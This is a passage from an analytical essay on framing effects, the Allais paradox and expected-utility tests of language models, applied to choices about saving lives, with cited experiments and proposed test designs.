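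Mandel replied that his results and theirs did not differ significantly. He also noted that participants in the replication seemed largely insensitive to the difference between exact and minimum numbers, so some may have paid little attention to the added word. But Fisher cites another team that used Mandel's "exactly" wording, with extra instructions meant to make participants read the numbers as exact, and still found an effect.

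DeKay's much larger experiment suggests that incomplete descriptions explain only part of the effect. When both options stated the good and bad results in full, participants chose the gamble 25.0 percent of the time under gain wording and 34.9 percent under loss wording. The gap was about 10 points, compared with 24 for the standard wording, averaged over people, crops, money and animals. Some of the reduction may have a different cause than ruling out the "at least" reading, since a full description also makes the sure option sound less purely good or purely bad. The language model GPT-3 showed a large framing effect even though Jones and Steinhardt wrote "exactly 200 people" in the prompt.

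Fisher ran two online experiments, with 305 and 308 participants, to test whether the effect depends on a difference in meaning. But in *Rationalising Framing Effects* she argues that showing how people read the number is not enough to show that the reversal is rational, because the reading could be a mistake. Some linguists hold that "200" conventionally means at least 200 and that context narrows it. Others think it can mean either at least 200 or exactly 200, and that the exact sense is dominant. The outbreak problem has support for both readings, because its figures are estimates, which leaves room for more survivors, but readers are told to assume that the estimates are exact.

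The "at least" reading also seems implausible for money, where similar shifts occur. Hardly anyone would take a sure gain of $500 to mean $500 or more.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, point out that a patient who hears that a treatment has an 80 percent survival rate also learns that the doctor chose to put it that way, and speakers don't choose their words at random. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had previously been full, and more likely to describe a research team by its number of successes if the team was strong.

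Sher and McKenzie show with Bayes' rule why this matters. Suppose half of all new treatments are better than the usual one, and that doctors quote the survival rate for 80 percent of the better treatments but only 40 percent of the others. Otherwise they quote the mortality rate. Then:

- P(better | survival rate quoted) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67
- P(better | mortality rate quoted) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

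With these invented figures, a patient who is keener on the treatment after hearing the survival rate is responding to evidence. Sher and McKenzie therefore revise description invariance to require the same decision only when two descriptions carry the same relevant information.

This defence works better for a single treatment than for the outbreak problem, where both options are described as gains or both as losses. For it to apply there, a speaker who describes both programmes in terms of lives saved would have to be hinting that the sure one is better. McKenzie and colleagues know of no evidence that establishes this.

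A model can reasonably infer something from wording if the speaker knows a relevant fact that the model doesn't and that fact affects the speaker's choice of words. This might be the case when a patient repeats a surgeon's phrase. The patient's own phrasing is more likely to reflect a worry, which is a reason to address the worry but not to judge the operation more dangerous. If a form always reports deaths, its wording gives no information about a particular case. If the prompt already states how the treatment compares with the usual one, the wording adds nothing to that comparison. A model that relies on such hints is also easy to manipulate, because anyone who wants a particular recommendation can choose words that favour it.

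### When neither option is clearly better

McKenzie and colleagues' other defence does apply to the outbreak problem. A reversal shows a mistake only if the chooser's own values make one option better. A risk-neutral chooser values the two programmes equally, so either choice is permissible under either wording.

Other choosers may have no settled preference. Someone might care about guaranteeing that some people survive and also about giving everyone a chance, without having decided how to weigh the two. They could remain undecided even if the sure option improved from 200 survivors to 201 or 210, whereas one extra survivor would break an exact tie. If the wording then determines the choice, neither choice is an error by the chooser's own values.

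But choices that are each permissible can be wasteful together. In the two emergencies above, an unsettled chooser might reasonably accept either option each time and still end up with 20 fewer survivors for no reduction in risk. An official who faced both emergencies could notice this and coordinate the choices, but a model that answers thousands of people in separate conversations usually can't, so it needs a consistent rule more than the official does.

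Kahneman and Tversky maintained that people who reverse their choices wish they had been consistent. McKenzie and colleagues gave participants both versions of a slightly modified outbreak problem, and 71 percent chose the sure option under gain wording, compared with 55 percent under loss wording. Participants then saw the versions side by side and rated how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4 overall and 1.3 among those who had reversed their choices. Arguments for and against answering both versions the same way hardly changed the ratings. These results cover only the 53 percent of participants who passed a comprehension check. They weaken the claim that people reject their own reversals, though people can be wrong about what is reasonable.

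In *Rational framing effects* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a person can rationally value the same act differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that both describe the same act. Kühberger recounts Bermúdez's example of Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy can see killing his daughter Iphigenia as following the will of the goddess Artemis or as murdering his child. Each description draws attention to a different reason, and Agamemnon would miss something important if he considered only one.

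Bermúdez treats the outbreak problem as a simpler case, in which the wording just primes caution or boldness, and McKenzie and colleagues note that he doesn't use his theory to explain simple risky choices. Kühberger also doubts that the theory could justify different responses to "70 percent success" and "30 percent failure". With 600 people at risk, the number who live fixes the number who die, so the second description adds no new reason for choosing either option. If anything, Bermúdez's argument supports considering a hard choice under several descriptions before answering, rather than simply accepting the user's.

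### Harming people and failing to save them

The wording "400 people will die" may introduce a new reason if it makes choosing that programme seem like killing people rather than failing to save them. Many philosophers think harming is worse than not aiding. For example, drowning someone in a pond seems worse than failing to pull out someone who is already drowning.

Tamara Horowitz, in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998), argued that prospect theory can explain the intuitions behind the distinction between causing harm and not aiding. *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (Colombo, 2018) sets out the reasoning. If people assume that someone will live, they see that person's death as a loss and describe causing it as harm. If they assume that the person will die, they see failing to rescue them as a missed gain and describe it as not aiding. Since wording can change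 what people assume, the moral distinction would be no more reliable than choices in the outbreak problem.

Frances Kamm replied in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction* (1998) and returned to the issue in *Intricate ethics* (2007). As Colombo reports her argument, the distinction between gains and losses is about how people end up, while the distinction between harming and not aiding is about how an agent brings that about. In the outbreak problem, the disease causes the deaths under either wording, so an official who picks a programme may fail to save people but doesn't kill them. Changing the wording can make those deaths look like losses or missed gains, but the official still kills no one, so the two distinctions can't be the same.

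*Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999) makes a different objection, that Horowitz misunderstands how people use reflection to assess their first moral reactions. Even if prospect theory explains a reaction, people can ask whether they endorse it after thinking it through.

Colombo agrees with Kamm that the distinctions differ, but suspects that wording affects both. She hypothesizes that "400 people will die" makes the sure option feel like doing harm, and that people gamble to avoid doing harm for certain. The published results fit both this hypothesis and the standard explanation, and she reports no experiment that could separate them. She also objects that Kamm can call every choice in the problem a failure to aid only because Kamm starts by defining harm as an intrusion on another person's body or possessions. But the official neither started the outbreak nor infected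 anyone, so Kamm's classification fits the stated facts better than the impression that the official is killing 400 people.

A different choice may be justified if the facts about causation change. Suppose a vaccine would kill 20 people who would otherwise have stayed well. Someone who thinks harming is worse than not aiding could refuse it, yet accept another programme that fails to save 20 people from the disease. Twenty people die in either case, but the vaccine causes the deaths in the first and the disease causes them in the second, so description invariance doesn't require the same answer.

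### What invariance requires of a model

Suppose a prompt states that exactly 200 of 600 people will live and the other 400 will die under one programme, and describes every outcome of the other programme just as fully. The disease causes all the deaths, and the user has no further knowledge for the wording to reveal. Rewriting the prompt to emphasise deaths instead of survivors then gives a model no reason to change its recommendation. Because models sample their answers, the requirement applies to probabilities:

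P(sure option | "saved" wording) = P(sure option | "die" wording)

A model that always takes the sure option satisfies invariance across framings, as does one that always gambles or picks at random, so we can't use invariance to tell which attitude to risk is right. A model can also change its tone without violating invariance, for instance by responding more gently to a user who writes about deaths.

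Some evidence suggests that the words of a story cause framing effects in models. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, found that the effects disappeared in GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 when he replaced stories with bare mathematics, though his stories were about business, careers, sport and international crises, not rescues. A model advising on a real emergency can't discard the story, because it may contain morally relevant facts, but it can check whether "200 saved" means exactly 200 or at least 200. If it means at least 200, the sure option may save more people on average than the gamble, and recommending it would not be a framing error.

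## Do models overvalue certainty or show the Allais pattern?

Some older models overvalued certainty in choices about money, much as people do. A small model that reasons before it answers seems to weigh probabilities almost exactly as stated, but most of the tests behind that finding were unlikely to detect an Allais pattern. Researchers gave these models Allais problems only about money and asked about lives only in other kinds of questions, so the evidence about lives is indirect.

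Researchers use two versions of the problem. Options A to D in the earlier rescue example make up a common-ratio test, because dividing the probabilities in A and B by four gives C and D. A common-consequence test instead swaps out a result that both options share:

| Option | Result | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 people saved for certain | 300 |
| B′ | 20% chance that 400 are saved, 75% chance that 300 are, 5% chance that nobody is | 305 |
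| C | 25% chance that 300 are saved, otherwise nobody | 75 |
| D | 20% chance that 400 are saved, otherwise nobody | 80 |

A and B′ both contain a 75 percent chance of saving 300 people. Replacing that chance in both with a 75 percent chance of saving nobody turns them into C and D. An expected-utility maximiser prefers A to B′ only if u(300) > 0.2 × u(400) + 0.75 × u(300), which simplifies to 0.25 × u(300) > 0.2 × u(400). That is also the condition for preferring C to D, so choosing A over B′ and D over C violates the independence axiom here too.

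### Early tests with money

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* gave the Allais problem to text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model violated the independence axiom, but in the opposite direction to people. In the rescue example, this would mean gambling when a certain outcome is available (B) and choosing the safer option when it is not (C).

GPT-4 did better, avoiding both versions of the Allais pattern in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*. It failed a test based on Ellsberg's problem, in which some probabilities are unknown, but passed when the prompt included general principles of rational choice.

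Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, asked whether training makes models more prone to the certainty effect. After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, and often on people's ratings of its answers. Itzhak and colleagues compared models before and after this tuning on 336 prompts in which both options were risky and 504 in which the safer option was certain. One pair of prompts repeated Kahneman and Tversky's choices between $3,000 and $4,000.

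The score is the share of answers that pick the safer option when it is certain, minus the share that pick it when it is not. A score of 0 means certainty made no difference, and 1 is the strongest possible effect in the direction seen in humans.

| Model family | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.24 (text-davinci-002), 0.67 (text-davinci-003) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 |
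| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The increase for T5, a Google model, was not statistically significant. Mistral offers a cleaner comparison than the OpenAI models, which may differ in more than their tuning, since the company has not published the details. But when Itzhak and colleagues put a few unrelated choices at the start of the prompt, such as one between a white and a black shirt, the untuned Mistral model's score rose from 0.03 to 0.31. The model may already have had the tendency and needed the examples to show what kind of answer was wanted.

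A model can also score zero without weighing the options consistently. In another of their tests, the original GPT-3 almost always picked the option listed last. A model that did the same here would score zero regardless of the amounts of money.

The early results also conflict. Text-davinci-003 shows a strong human-like effect in one study and the opposite violation in another. GPT-4 passes in one study, but in Itzhak and colleagues' test it scores 0.20 when given one example, compared with 0.43 for text-davinci-003 in the same format. Differences in prompts, prizes or the handling of inconsistent answers may explain these conflicts.

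### How randomness can imitate the pattern

Suppose a model follows expected utility but makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. The model will therefore choose less reliably between C and D than between A and B, even if it gives certainty no special weight.

To put numbers on this, let saving nobody have a utility of 0 and saving 400 a utility of 1. Let d be the safer option's expected utility minus the riskier one's, and let the chance of picking the safer option be 1/(1 + e^(−20d)). Two choosers with the same amount of noise then behave as follows:

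| Chooser | Picks A over B | Picks C over D |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, u(300) = 0.9 | 88% | 62% |
| Risk-neutral, u(300) = 0.75 | 27% | 44% |

The cautious and risk-neutral choosers both have preferences that satisfy the independence axiom, but their choices can look like violations of it. The cautious chooser takes the safer option much more often when it is certain, which looks like a certainty effect. The risk-neutral chooser takes it less often when it is certain, which looks like the reversed violation in the text-davinci-003 study.

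*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) distinguishes a weak test from a strong one. The weak test rejects expected utility whenever the share choosing A differs from the share choosing C. The strong test rejects it only if the majority switches, for example if most answers favour A over B but most favour D over C. Noise like that in the table pulls both shares towards one half but not across it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that the strong test stays unbiased under a wide range of assumptions about random choice.

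The weak test is also fair if a chooser's tastes vary from moment to moment but each momentary taste obeys expected utility. Every taste that favours A then also favours C, so the shares of choices for A and C must match. It is hard to know whether the randomness in a language model's sampling acts like this, as a draw from several consistent ways of answering, or like a mistake in comparing two options.

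Evidence for the common-ratio effect in people depends heavily on the test. Echenique and Tserenjigmid find the effect in 79 percent of 143 experiments under the weak test and in 41 percent under the strong one. Another 7 percent show a reversed effect under the strong test.

Itzhak and colleagues' score is a weak test, but a score above 0.5 also implies a majority switch. For text-davinci-003, certainty raised the share of safer choices by 67 percentage points, so that share must have started at 33 percent or less and ended at 67 percent or more. This result meets the stricter standard, at least for all the model's answers combined. The scores between 0.17 and 0.43 could come from a majority switch or from a cautious model with some noise. Because the tuned models always gave their most likely answer, any noise would come from differences between prompts, not from sampling.

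### Do reasoning models satisfy the axioms?

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on four axioms that together imply expected utility.

| Axiom | What it requires | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The chooser can compare any two options | Ask twice with the options in a different order; the answer must stay the same |
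| Transitivity | Preferring X to Y and Y to Z means preferring X to Z | Ask about all three pairs |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse result is exactly as good as a result in between | Offer a sure $20 or a gamble on $30 and $10, and raise the chance of $30 in steps; the model must switch only once |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third prospect doesn't change the preference | Compare the answers before and after mixing |

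Models that wrote out their reasoning satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered directly. Tak and colleagues found the direct answers so inconsistent that they considered it baseless to use such models in economic settings.

The independence test is weak evidence about the Allais pattern, though, because its prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction and calculates correctly will choose by expected value, and such choices can't violate independence. In the example that Tak and colleagues print, one option is also clearly better. It offers a 67 percent chance of $30, while the other offers the same chance of $20, and both otherwise pay $10. The Allais problem is difficult because the chooser must give up either safety or a larger prize, and this example has no such trade-off.

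A separate experiment on risk is more informative, because its prompts set no goal. Models chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30 to 70 percent chance of a prize. The gamble's expected value ranged from 15 percent below the sure sum to 15 percent above it. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at about the point where their expected values were equal. Models without reasoning often responded only weakly to the difference in expected value. In the rescue example, B saves about 7 percent more people on average than A, so a model that treated lives as Qwen3-4B treated dollars would choose B.

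Tak and colleagues also estimated how much weight Qwen3-4B gives to each probability. They used the formula

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

where p is the stated probability and w(p) is its weight. If α and β both equal 1, the formula reduces to w(p) = p and every probability counts at face value. With α at 0.65 and β at 1, chosen here for illustration, chances of 80, 25 and 20 percent have weights of 0.69, 0.29 and 0.26. As in the earlier example of prospect theory, such weights lead someone who values each life equally to choose A and D. The fitted curve for Qwen3-4B was close to a straight line, which leaves little room for this pattern.

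This is better evidence against a certainty effect than the axiom scores, but it comes from one small model and from separate choices about money, not from Allais pairs. It also applies only to the model's ordinary behaviour, because prompts that told it to act afraid made it refuse almost every gamble.

A model that ignores the appeal of certainty might serve some users badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose between money gambles and then write instructions for Claude Opus 4.5, which tried to predict their later choices. It got 71 percent right from the instructions and 74 percent right when it saw their earlier choices instead. The choices included two sets of common-ratio and common-consequence problems, which test for Allais-type preferences. Each person could violate independence up to four times, in either direction, and each violation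 lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points when the model had the instructions and by 2.6 when it had the earlier choices.

### Unknown probabilities

Qwen3-4B handled stated probabilities steadily, but it did not handle unknown ones the same way. Tak and colleagues offered models a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two urns. The first held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the second held 50 balls in an unspecified mixture. Most models chose the first urn almost every time, far more consistently than people usually do.

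The version of Olmo 3 that answers directly mostly chose between the urns by the order in which they appeared, which made it look like a neutral exception. Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of Qwen3-4B, behaved erratically, and its answers changed depending on whether reasoning was on.

Choosing the known urn once does not violate expected utility, because the chooser may suspect that the other urn holds fewer red balls. Ellsberg's problem can reveal an inconsistency because it also offers the prize for black. Anyone who prefers the known urn for both colours is acting as if the unknown urn were less than half red and also less than half black, which is impossible if it holds only those two colours. Tak and colleagues always made red the winning colour, so their results fit either a suspicion that the unknown urn held fewer red balls or a dislike of vagueness.

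The results also don't show how much a model would give up to avoid an unknown probability. If it treats the unknown urn as half red, the two options have the same expected value, so it gives up nothing by picking the known one. Even a very slight preference could then produce the same choice every time. An experimenter could measure the strength of the preference by removing red balls from the known urn until the model switched.

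A rescue version might offer two treatments for 100 patients. One has a 50 percent chance of saving them all, based on many trials, and the other is new and has no track record. If a model had no reason to think the new treatment's chance was below 50 percent, but still chose the first treatment when its chance fell to 40 percent, it might be giving up 10 lives on average to avoid unknown odds. The urn results make this behaviour plausible but can't establish it, because they involve only money.

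### Lives in the appendices

Some of Tak and colleagues' moral questions do involve lives. One set of three, used to test transitivity, compares telling a lie that saves someone's life with telling the truth or staying silent, either of which leads to a death. Every outcome in this set is certain, so it doesn't test attitudes to risk. The scores for each axiom also combine different kinds of question.

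An appendix includes one gamble over lives. The sure option saves one person. The other has a 25 percent chance of saving five people and a 75 percent chance of saving three, for an average of 3.5. Even its worst result saves two more people than the sure option, so no attitude to risk could justify refusing it.

Tak and colleagues print two answers to this question, both from Qwen3-4B when instructed to act out an emotion. When told to be angry, the model chose the gamble. When told to be afraid, it correctly calculated the gamble's average of 3.5 and repeatedly leaned towards the gamble, but chose to save one person on the grounds that a frightened person would. It also mentioned a fear of saving nobody, which was impossible under either option.

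These two transcripts show that a role can override a correct calculation about lives, but not how the model answers without a role. A question with one clearly better option also can't measure ordinary caution.

### The expected-utility test in *Utility Engineering*

A different kind of test asks whether one set of utilities can explain a model's choices about both certain and uncertain outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They then fitted utilities that best explained the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance of preferring x to y is

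P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as x pulls ahead.

Mazeika and colleagues include gambles among the options that models compare. A model might have to compare a coin flip for $100 with a kayak, and the fitting procedure assigns the coin flip its own utility. The researchers then compare this utility with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of $100 and nothing. Under expected utility theory, the two should match. The average gap between them shrank as models became larger and more capable.

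They also found that stronger models came closer to expected utility when the prompt left the probabilities unstated. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the average utility of victories by individual Democratic candidates, weighted by how likely each victory was. The gap tended to be smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge (correlation −0.68).

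A model can pass this test and still be very cautious about lives. Suppose its utilities are 0 for saving nobody, 0.9 for saving 300 people and 1 for saving 400. An 80 percent chance of saving 400 should then have a utility of 0.8. If the fitted utility is 0.8, the model passes, but it still prefers saving 300 for certain, which saves 20 fewer lives on average. The test checks only whether the model averages utilities correctly. To be risk-neutral, the model's utilities would also have to rise in proportion to the number of lives saved.

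Mazeika and colleagues' own results suggest that they don't rise in step. When they varied the quantity of a good, including human lives in different countries, a logarithmic curve often fitted the utilities very well:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

On such a curve, going from 100 to 200 lives saved adds as much utility as going from 200 to 400. An expected-utility maximiser would therefore be indifferent between saving 200 people for certain and a coin flip between saving 100 and saving 400. The coin flip saves 250 on average, so the risk premium is 50 lives, or 20 percent of that average.

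That figure is calculated from the curve, not taken from a choice that any model made. The curve also can't hold near zero, because the logarithm falls without limit as N approaches zero. It would make any gamble with some chance of saving nobody worse than saving one person for certain. The fitted utilities also depend on how consistently a model prefers one outcome to another. A model might choose less consistently between 300 and 400 lives than between 1 and 101 because the first two numbers look more alike, which could bend the curve even if the model valued each life equally.

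The average gap is also a crude measure of the certainty effect because it pools many gambles. It could shrink even if a bias towards guaranteed results remained. In the rescue example, the result depends on a difference of 20 lives in 320, which a small error in a fitted utility could hide.

Mazeika and colleagues found that when models had no clear preference, they often gave the same letter whichever option it stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B. Averaging over both orders of the options, which treats these answers as indifference, made the utilities much better at predicting other choices. Tak and colleagues count the same behaviour as a failure of completeness, so some of the failures they report may be indifference.

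### Choosing one gamble but pricing the other higher

The evidence so far comes from choices. Asking a model to value each gamble instead would give a certainty equivalent in one step, but the values models state are often inconsistent with their choices.

In a 2026 experiment with 25,920 calls, four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro) faced pairs of money gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a poor chance of a large prize. In separate conversations, each model chose between the two and set a selling price for each. The models often chose the safer gamble but set a higher price on the riskier one, a reversal that psychologists first documented in people in the 1970s.

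If c is the share of choices for the safer gamble and v is the share of price comparisons that rank it higher, then choice and price disagree at a rate of

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

A model that chose the safer gamble 90 percent of the time but priced it higher 40 percent of the time would have a rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 percent.

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
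| All disagreements | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |

One kind of disagreement was more than four times as common as the other, whereas random answers would produce both equally often. The total alone would be weak evidence, because a model that answered at random would disagree with itself half the time. The models also rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles when there was no trade-off. More reasoning reduced the reversals in all four models but did not eliminate them.

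One explanation, which the experiment could not confirm, is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the size of the prize. Prices also depend on whether the model is buying or selling. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B about everyday items such as mugs and notebooks, the lowest price it would accept averaged $5.17 and the highest price it would pay averaged $7.89. People usually want more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

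Random errors also cause a problem when an experimenter asks for the number of lives that would make two options equally good. Suppose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. The experimenter first asks how many people a rescue that is sure to succeed must save to be as good as an 80 percent chance of saving 400. The answer is 256, because √256 = 16 = 0.8 × √400. The experimenter then asks how many people a rescue with a 25 percent chance of success must aim to save to be as good as a 20 percent chance of saving 400. The answer is again 256.

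If the chooser misjudges the gamble's expected utility by 2, upwards or downwards with equal probability, the answers in the first task become 324 and 196, which average 260. In the second task, dividing by the 25 percent chance makes the error four times as large, so the answers become 576 and 64, which average 320. The chooser seems to demand fewer lives when they are certain, although its underlying preferences obey expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that, under some common assumptions about noise, almost any pair of average valuations is compatible with expected utility. Noise could distort a model's answers in the same way if an experimenter asks it how many certain rescues a gamble is worth.

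### A sound test with lives

The example with 300 and 400 lives needs changes before it can serve as a test. Its proportions match Kahneman and Tversky's well-known problem with $3,000 and $4,000, so a model might recognise it. It also offers only one sure rescue, so a model that chose B and D could be risk-neutral or have a certainty effect too weak to outweigh the 20 extra expected lives.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that whether the common-ratio pattern appears depends heavily on the prizes and probabilities used. They simulated a chooser who follows prospect theory and therefore overvalues certainty. This chooser showed the pattern in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. In all 383, the sure result was worth between 80 and 120 percent of the gamble's expected value.

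A better test would vary the size of the safer rescue, N, and look for the point at which the model switches:

| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | N people saved for certain | 75% chance that 420 are saved |
| Nearly certain | 96% chance that N are saved | 72% chance that 420 are saved |
| Uncertain | 40% chance that N are saved | 30% chance that 420 are saved |

N runs from 240 to 380 in steps of 10, a range that includes 315, where the expected values are equal. The switching point is the N at which the model picks each option in half its runs. An expected-utility maximiser has the same switching point in all three rows, because in each row it is indifferent when u(N) = 0.75 × u(420). That point is 315 for a risk-neutral model and might be 280 for a model whose utility flattens out. Random mistakes of the kind in the earlier table make the switch more gradual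 but don't move the switching point.

A model that overvalues certainty would switch at a lower number in the first row than in the third. If it accepted 270 certain rescues but needed N to reach 310 in the third row, any N between those figures, such as 300, would produce the Allais pattern. The middle row helps to identify the cause by replacing the guarantee with a 96 percent chance, much as Ellis and Huang used a 95 percent chance in place of a sure payment. If the switching point jumped as soon as the guarantee was removed, the model would be responding to the guarantee itself. A steadier rise across the three rows would suggest that it gives too little weight to high probabilities in general.

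The prompts should state exactly how many people live and die under every outcome, so that "300 saved" can't be read as "at least 300 saved". They should not tell the model to maximise anything. Each version needs many runs in new conversations, with the options in both orders and the story in several wordings. Repeating the test with the same numbers in dollars would show whether models choose differently when lives are at stake. Running each model with and without written reasoning would show whether a certainty effect remains when the model writes out the arithmetic.

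## Can it be rational to prefer the certain rescue?

Even a sound test could show only that a model gives extra weight to certainty, not that it is wrong to do so. Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong for people. A review of Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists the possible responses to the Allais pattern: give up expected utility theory, call the pattern irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the pattern fits the theory. The pattern's popularity doesn't settle the matter. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, remarks that a gap between theory and practice may be irrelevant to how people should choose. Most of this debate is about money, and the rescue examples below apply its arguments to lives.

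### "Shut up and multiply"

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about lives directly in *Circular Altruism* (2008) (the same passages appear in *Feeling Moral* on Read the Sequences). He compares saving 400 people for certain with a 90 percent chance of saving 500. The gamble saves 450 on average, so he calls the usual preference for the sure option foolish and says the right response is to "shut up and multiply". He argues that a decision-maker's comfort with a plan counts for nothing against a human life.

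His conclusion assumes that every life saved adds the same value and that a rational chooser maximises expected utility. Someone who accepts only the second assumption can still take the sure option if u(400) > 0.9 × u(500). The last 100 people would then add less than a ninth of the value of the first 400, although they are a quarter as many. Each of them would count, on average, for less than 45 percent as much as each of the first 400, which is hard to defend when all 500 are strangers.

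Explaining caution this way also has odd consequences when the stakes are larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who maximise expected utility. If they would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. The theorem concerns the shape of u, so it applies to lives too. An official who refused an even chance of 100 fewer or 110 more survivors, however many people would otherwise survive, would also have to refuse an even chance of 1,000 fewer or a million more.

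Yudkowsky adds that most people switch to the gamble when the sure option is reworded as "100 people die". This counts against people who switch, but not against someone who takes the sure option under both wordings. The essay's title refers to a different failing, circular preferences, which the Allais pattern doesn't involve. Someone can prefer 300 certain rescues to an 80 percent chance of 400, and a 20 percent chance of 400 to a 25 percent chance of 300, without having circular preferences. The case against the pattern therefore depends on the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* calls the other three axioms of expected utility relatively uncontroversial.

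### Savage's numbered tickets

Savage's reasoning is easiest to follow if one of 100 numbered tickets decides what happens. This table adapts Pawitan and Lee's table for Allais's original problem, with lives in place of money.

| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 saved | 100 saved | 100 saved | 100 |
| 2 | Nobody | 200 saved | 100 saved | 109 |
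| 3 | 100 saved | 100 saved | Nobody | 11 |
| 4 | Nobody | 200 saved | Nobody | 20 |

The Allais pattern is to prefer plan 1, the certain rescue, to plan 2, but plan 4 to plan 3. On tickets 12 to 100, 100 people live under both plan 1 and plan 2, and nobody lives under plan 3 or plan 4, so these tickets are no reason to prefer either plan in each pair. Both choices should therefore depend only on tickets 1 to 11, where plan 3 is identical to plan 1 and plan 4 is identical to plan 2. Anyone who prefers plan 1 to plan 2 should therefore prefer plan 3 to plan 4.

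Savage illustrated the principle with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrats won, so he concludes that he should buy it. Savage knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance". Pawitan and Lee object that the example involves only two options, whereas the principle compares four. They think the example better illustrates dominance, the rule that an option that is better whatever happens is better overall. Neither plan 1 nor plan 2 is better on every ticket, so someone can accept dominance and still show the Allais pattern.

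The principle also doesn't determine which preference to give up. When Savage corrected his own answers, he kept the certain prize and changed the other choice. In the rescue version, this would mean choosing plans 1 and 3, which saves 9 fewer lives on average in each choice than the alternative. The Allais chooser loses those 9 expected lives in only one of the choices. Becoming consistent in Savage's way would therefore save fewer lives on average, while switching to plans 2 and 4 would save more.

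Pawitan and Lee suggest that giving up the certain prize is the more consistent correction. If ticket 1 saved nobody under any plan, plan 2 would be at least as good as plan 1 on every ticket and better on ten, and the same would hold for plan 4 against plan 3. When ticket 1 instead saves 100 people under plans 1 and 3, most people still prefer plan 4 to plan 3, but they switch from plan 2 to plan 1 because that one ticket makes plan 1's rescue certain. Under another of Savage's axioms, a sufficiently small change in probability can't reverse a strict preference. The axiom doesn't specify that 1 percent is small enough, so the switch goes against the idea behind the axiom without strictly violating it.

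In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak explains why someone might refuse to ignore the shared tickets. Her imaginary chooser, Maurice, considers the worst outcome he could get. In the rescue version, plan 1 guarantees 100 survivors and plan 2 could leave none, while plans 3 and 4 could both leave none. Crossing out tickets 12 to 100 removes this difference between the two pairs. If a guaranteed minimum matters, the shared tickets are relevant, so Savage's table alone can't persuade someone who values that minimum.

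### Plans that the chooser later abandons

Another argument for independence is that Allais choosers fail by their own standards. *The Allais Paradox*, also by Yudkowsky and on the Read the Sequences site, describes someone who pays a penny to switch to a riskier prize before a die roll and another penny to switch back afterwards. The same can happen with the earlier choice between saving 300 people for certain and an 80 percent chance of saving 400.

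Suppose a storm leaves only a 25 percent chance that the boats can sail. The crew will follow the safe plan unless told otherwise, and each change of plan delays the rescue, so one person they would have saved dies.

1. Before the weather is known, the safe plan offers a 25 percent chance of saving 300 people, and switching offers a 20 percent chance of saving 399. An Allais chooser with strong enough preferences switches.
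2. The weather clears. The chooser can now continue with an 80 percent chance of saving 399, or switch back and save 298 for certain. The chooser switches back.

Keeping the original plan would have saved 300 people. If the storm had continued, nobody would have survived under either plan, so the two switches can only reduce the number of people saved.

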